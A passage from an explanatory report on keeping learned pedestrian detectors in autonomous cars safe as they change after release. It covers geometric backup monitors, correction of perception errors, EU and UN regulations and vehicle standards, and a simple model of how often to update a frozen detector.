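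The shape of the strip mattered a great deal in simulations at up to 30 km/h, in which the researchers put a cylinder 60 centimetres high at the outer edge of the car's path. A simple four-sided zone always detected the cylinder, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials. A strip traced from the car's two rear corners failed to detect it in 57.74% of trials. With the full swept strip, the car detected the cylinder and stopped in time in every trial.

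For moving objects, the backup predicts whether the object will still be in the strip when the car arrives. Without a reliable speed for the object, it can brake after two scans if the object is in the strip, but it cannot react to someone approaching from the side until they overlap the strip. At 30 km/h the car needs roughly 7 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a person who steps out closer than that. The backup also depends on the main system for the planned path, so if the car departs from that path, the backup monitors the wrong piece of road.

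Both detectors can also fail together. Heavy rain degrades lidar and cameras, and many learned detectors use lidar data as well. *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that no sensor fails. A backup with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would share fewer of these failures, but developers would need a new proof of what it can detect.

### Correcting the learned detector instead

Another approach keeps the learned perception and allows for its likely errors. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on a simulated car following another vehicle. They drove the car in 20 kinds of weather and recorded each estimate from the perception system with the true state. They then trained a second network on about 5,000 such pairs to predict what the true state might be, given an estimate.

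During driving, the system takes the most dangerous of the plausible states and acts on it. If perception puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres, but past errors suggest that it could be anywhere between 18 and 34 metres, the car behaves as if it were at 18. The method picks the state

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x\,\in\,M^{-1}(y)\,\cap\,R} J(x)$$

where $M^{-1}(y)$ is the set of states that could have produced the estimate $y$, $R$ is the set of states from which the car can still stay safe, and $J$ measures risk.

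Without the correction, 45 of 54 combinations of weather, road and controller ended in a collision or a lane departure. With it, 33 of those 45 ended safely, taking on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The method's safety proof requires the true state to stay inside the predicted set, and in the other 12 it was at times outside. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

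Using a second network to correct the detector's estimates is a poor defence against distortion. The second network learns the errors of one version of the detector, and an update can change those errors. Developers would have to collect new pairs of estimates and true values after each update, which is impossible if the car changes its own weights between trips. The method also can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no estimated distance to correct. Miao and colleagues tested it only on lanes and the vehicle ahead.

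*TRIM* (2026) monitors statistics of the signals inside a lidar detector over several frames to estimate whether the detector is missing something. On nuScenes, using several frames worked better than one. The paper presents the method as a lightweight warning signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. Updating the detector changes these signals, so a monitor of this kind would probably need retraining too.

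### The EU AI Act

Laws and standards take different approaches to learning after release, and few mention it directly. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 mentions it directly in two places.

Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Self-labelling creates this kind of feedback loop. The Article allows systems to keep learning if the developer controls the loop. It also names backup and fail-safe plans, which would include a Simplex design, as ways to make a system robust.

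Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A developer might specify that the system will adapt its normalisation statistics to fog, and explain how it will still meet the requirements as it adapts. The Article does not require a separate score for pedestrians.

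Neither provision applies directly to a type-approved car. In type approval, an authority approves a vehicle model before it is sold. The EU's type-approval laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B from most of the Act. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

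Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43. Later vehicle rules can therefore apply Article 15's duty to control feedback loops to cars, but Article 43's allowance for changes determined in advance does not reach cars through this route. For a delivery robot that needs no type approval, the provisions that apply depend on the product laws that cover it.

### Vehicle regulations and standards

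For type-approved vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, matters more. It requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates. They must record which software version each approved system has, check whether an update affects an approved system, and involve the approval authority if it does.

The regulation is poorly suited to learning on the vehicle, which it does not mention. It treats an update as a package that changes the software from one identifiable version to another. If 10,000 cars each adjusted their own weights every day, they would create 10,000 new versions a day, with no package to assess and no record that matched the software in any car. In practice, the regulation favours learning in a data centre followed by a normal update.

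It has no pedestrian test of its own. UN Regulation No. 152, a separate rule on automatic emergency braking, includes one in which a dummy crosses the road in good light. If an update affects emergency braking, the manufacturer must make sure the car still complies. Passing the test is useful evidence that the car detects pedestrians, but a car could pass even if its detector had become much worse at detecting people at night or when they are half hidden.

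The UN has also been working on a regulation for automated driving systems as a whole. The text its working party on automated vehicles approved in early 2026 relies on audits, tests, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. A developer whose system kept learning on the road would have to keep that argument true as the system changed. The working party has also discussed separate guidance on AI. The United States is outside this system of type approval, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

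ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary document published in 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers training data, testing, monitoring in operation and what to do when a model changes. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case in which the developer argues that changes in learned behaviour after release do not make the product unsafe. Both documents address hazards such as missed pedestrians, but neither sets a minimum detection recall.

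Standards also affect the backup. Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, and DO-178C, its counterpart for aircraft software, as prohibiting a safety layer from using unverifiable information from a learned component. They use lane markings to try to justify an exception.

Aviation authorities have been the most cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It treats the two separately, starting with learned systems.

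| Rule or guidance | Learning after release | Separate evidence for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Limits it by requiring control of feedback loops; not directly applicable to type-approved cars | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Limits it to changes described in advance, unless the system is assessed again; not directly applicable to type-approved cars | No |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Limits it through checks on each update | Only through other rules, such as No. 152 |
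| UN text on automated driving | Limits it through the safety case and monitoring | No fixed detection score |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary; mainly require documented evidence | No fixed detection score |
| EASA guidance | Outside its scope | Not applicable |
| FAA roadmap | Handled separately from fixed systems | Not applicable |

None of these rules sets a limit on how much pedestrian recall may fall from one version to the next. A developer could follow all of them and still release an update that is worse at detecting pedestrians, if nobody measured the change.

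### The case for freezing, and its cost

The argument for freezing a model after release is that cars on the road then run the same model that was tested. Because its weights no longer change, overwriting, self-labelling and reward-driven drift can't do harm. Every car running a given version responds the same way to the same input, so a fault found in one car can be fixed in all of them. The developer can also return to a known version.

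But a frozen detector's surroundings keep changing. E-scooters appear, people wear different clothes, and a company moves its cars to a city with snow. Freezing prevents forgetting, but the clear-weather detector that Mirza and colleagues left unchanged lost most of its accuracy in simulated fog.

Sha and colleagues described the same problem in factories in 1995. In one anecdote, a research department found a way to improve a product with a minor change to the control software. The factory never adopted it because the last attempt to modify the program had shut down production, and the line manager would not risk another shutdown. They thought such caution was reasonable but held back industry as a whole. The equivalent for a car would be a developer who knows how to detect wheelchair users better but does not dare release the update.

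A geometric backup goes out of date more slowly than a learned detector. It has no list of classes, so it treats a new type of scooter as another obstacle. It still depends on the sensor, so if engineers install a lidar with different beam angles or change the mounting height, they have to recalculate the minimum height and the speed limit.

How long to keep a learned detector frozen depends on how quickly it ages and how often updates go wrong. Suppose its pedestrian miss rate rises by $d$ percentage points a month as the world changes, and each update removes that rise. Each update also has a probability $q$ of bringing an undetected loss of $s$ points, which the developer finds and reverses after $h$ months. With $T$ months between updates, the average extra miss rate is

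$$E(T) = \frac{dT}{2} + \frac{q\,s\,h}{T}$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2qsh/d}$. The values below are invented: $d = 0.05$, $s = 2$ and $h = 1$.

| Chance that an update brings an undetected loss | Best interval between updates | Average extra misses at that interval | Average extra misses with four updates a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 months | 0.14 points | 0.81 points |
| 1% | 0.9 months | 0.04 points | 0.09 points |

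If the developer never updated the detector, its miss rate would be 1.2 points higher after two years, and 0.6 points higher on average over that period. With a weak release test, four updates a month would be enough to do worse than that average. A better test makes it safe to update more often, so it reduces the harm from ageing as well as from distortion.

Learning on the vehicle is equivalent to making $T$ very short and skipping the release test. It could still be worthwhile if the car adapted only a small part of the model, such as normalisation statistics for fog, and reset that part often. A fixed backup would catch some of the failures, mainly failures to detect stationary obstacles at moderate speed in clear air. The safety of pedestrians who are moving, or whom the detector misclassifies, would depend on untested weights.
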